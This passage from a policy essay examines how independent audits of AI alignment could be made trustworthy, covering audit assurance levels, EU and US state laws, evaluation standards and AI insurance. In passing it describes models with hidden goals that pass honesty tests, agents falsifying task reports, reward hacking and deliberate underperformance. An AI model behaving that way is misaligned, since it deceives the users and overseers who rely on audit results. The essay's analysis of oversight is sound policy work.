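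The council did test vendors' ability to find flaws, but passing didn't show that a vendor would fail a paying customer for them. In 2007, the council's general manager said the council wouldn't investigate a vendor whose certified customer was later hacked. By 2019 it was stricter, telling Rahaman and colleagues that it kept changing its tests so that vendors couldn't prepare for them, and that it warned or removed vendors after their customers complained. However, customers who want an easy pass are unlikely to report a lenient vendor.

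A better check is to send each vendor a faulty shop that looks like any other customer, as Rahaman and colleagues did. A regulator could test AI assessors in a similar way, by asking a developer to include a model with a planted flaw among the models it gives an assessor, without telling her which one it is. If she reported no problems, her other clean reports would deserve little trust. A single planted flaw would be a weak test, though, because a competent assessor could miss it by bad luck, and planted flaws may differ from natural ones.

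### How much an AI audit could establish

A law that simply requires "an audit" leaves the developer free to buy a superficial one. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would allow a law or a contract to be more specific:

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the model, including its written reasoning, and limited internal information | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
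| 2 | Several months or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training data and logs, interviews with staff | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving her | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
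| 4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for any company whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that have recently been within three months of the best. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, but in January 2026 they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

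The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well controlled, while the developer's own staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. At level 3, someone other than the developer would also have to pay the auditor, which would remove the main conflict of interest described in the previous section.

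Apollo's four-month assignment inside OpenAI is close to level 2 in time and access. But level 2 also requires an auditor to look at the company's practices more broadly, and Apollo's complaint about the assignment's narrow scope suggests that Apollo can't do that.

The levels mostly describe how well an audit resists deception by the company, not by the model. Even complete access won't help an auditor find a hidden goal that nobody knows how to recognise. Brundage and colleagues accept this for level 3, where the remaining uncertainties include unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. They call level 3 "high assurance", which a buyer could easily misread as a promise about the model's goals.

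### What the law requires in late 2026

| Law or code | Is an outside assessment compulsory? | Does it cover alignment? | Who checks the assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign, with two exceptions | Yes, under loss of control | The developer has to choose a qualified one |
| California's SB 53 | No | Partly | It requires no assessor |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Partly | It requires no assessor |
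| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes, every year from 2028 | Mainly through the developer's own safety framework | The law sets rules for access and reporting |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Apparently not | It depends on the standard the auditor uses | The state designates some auditors and registers others |

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. Developers may choose other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that follow it must assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control over a model.

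Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's rules on outside evaluators. A developer that signs the Code must have independent evaluators assess its model and give them adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. That is better access than most evaluators have had. But the developer can skip the assessment if the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are this scarce.

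SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that both laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could presumably comply by reporting that no outsider was involved. New York's bill originally required outside auditors, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version dropped this requirement.

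The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a model evading the control of its developer or user only if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that habitually cheats on programming tasks might worry a customer, but it would fall well short of that threshold.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement doesn't begin until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*), so nobody yet knows how good these audits will be.

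Much will depend on what auditors check when they assess compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the law as requiring each developer to write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer promises in its framework to run one honesty test before each release, an auditor can confirm that it ran the test, even if a model with a hidden goal would pass easily. The audit would still be useful, because some developers might otherwise skip the test. But a hospital that read "the auditor found full compliance" could think the auditor had judged the model itself.

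California has started to regulate AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the state will designate as competent to assess AI. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity and requires the state to set up a public registry by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*.

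A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes two kinds of audit that these bodies could do. One checks whether a system complies with state law, and the other checks whether it meets an "advanced safety standard". The second could cover alignment if somebody wrote a suitable standard.

Designation would keep out incompetent auditors, but it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the competent ones. The card council also approved its vendors, and four of them certified the faulty shop. California would also need to repeat some of the verifiers' work or test them with planted flaws. Brundage and colleagues suggest a national "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees America's financial auditors. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

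Regulation can also require too much too early. The American Enterprise Institute argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a strong reason not to write a particular test into law, especially for hidden goals, where the best test of 2026 may look hopeless by 2028. It is a weaker reason not to require independent auditors, because lawmakers can specify who must do the work and who must check it, and leave the choice of tests open.

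### Standards that leave out alignment

A law that leaves the choice of tests open needs a technical standard to refer to, or at least a body of good practice. The most official attempt to provide either comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. Its *Best Practice* of July 2026 gives outside evaluators sensible advice, such as defining exactly what they want to measure before they start and checking automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample.

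But the document mainly covers automatic tests of what a model can do. It excludes propensity tests (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. These make up most of an alignment diagnostic, so an assessor could follow all of the document's advice without testing whether a model deceives its users.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook has the same gap. It tells evaluators to check for reward hacking and deliberate underperformance, but only as things that could distort a test of ability.

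Capability tests are easier to standardise because evaluators know they should try to raise the model's score. They give it better tools and more time until the score stops rising. In one set of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, letting the model process ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising. An evaluator can honestly report such a score as the minimum the model can do.

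There is no equivalent for misbehaviour. Suppose an agent falsifies reports in 1% of short tasks and 8% of long ones. Both figures are correct, and without an agreed standard a developer can publish only the 1%. Similarly, OpenAI points out that software that lets a model work for longer may also change which kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to look for.

A standard could still help by requiring evaluators to report results separately for short and long tasks, and to justify their choice of tasks by how customers use the model. That would make it harder to pick a flattering number, though it wouldn't solve the problem of hidden goals.

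### Would insurers pay for accurate tests?

An insurer that relies on a clean report has a direct interest in its accuracy, because the insurer pays if the report is wrong. By contrast, a vendor that had certified a shop didn't automatically pay anything if the shop lost its customers' card details.

Insurers could also solve the problem of customers waiting for each other to pay. In the earlier example, an assessment cost $5 million and was worth $20,000 to each customer. An insurer that covered the relevant losses of 300 customers would gain $6 million from the assessment, which is more than it cost. But the insurer might keep the result secret so that rival insurers couldn't use it for free.

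To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how large they are. Companies can collect this data fairly quickly for everyday accidents with AI agents, such as deleted databases and mistaken refunds, but almost none exists for serious harm caused by an AI with a hidden goal.

Suppose an insurer has covered 2,000 companies for a year without a loss of this kind. If the companies' risks were independent, the insurer could be 95% confident that a company's yearly chance of a loss was below about 0.15%. For a loss of $50 million, the average claims cost per company could therefore be anything from almost nothing to about $75,000 a year.

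Even this is too optimistic, because the companies' risks aren't independent. If all 2,000 use the same model, they share any hidden goal it has, so the insurer has observed only one model. If 20 unrelated models each went a year without such a loss, the chance of a loss per model could still be as high as 14%. By then, the developers would probably have replaced all 20.

Shared models also make losses harder for an insurer to bear. Suppose 300 customers each have $1 million of cover and a 1% chance of a claim every year. The insurer expects to pay $3 million a year. If the risks are independent, it will rarely pay much more than twice that. But if all the claims come from the same flaw, it will usually pay nothing and occasionally have to pay $300 million at once.

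Insurers can exclude these losses from their policies. Brundage and colleagues write that insurers have been asking regulators about exclusions for AI. The group wants governments to decide quickly whether to allow them, and to require any AI developer that sells to the government to have explicit cover for AI risks. Two of the group work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain from more demand for such cover, but the proposal makes sense because an insurer that has excluded misalignment has no reason to pay for an accurate test of it.

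Insurers could start by offering explicit cover with a low limit. If an insurer capped its total payments for misalignment at $10 million per model, across all the model's customers, one bad model couldn't bankrupt the insurer. It would still lose money by trusting a lenient assessor, and it would start to collect the claims data it now lacks. But a $10 million limit would justify spending only a small fraction of that amount on tests. If a level 2 audit cost $1 million, the audit would have to lower the chance of a full payout by more than ten percentage points to pay for itself.
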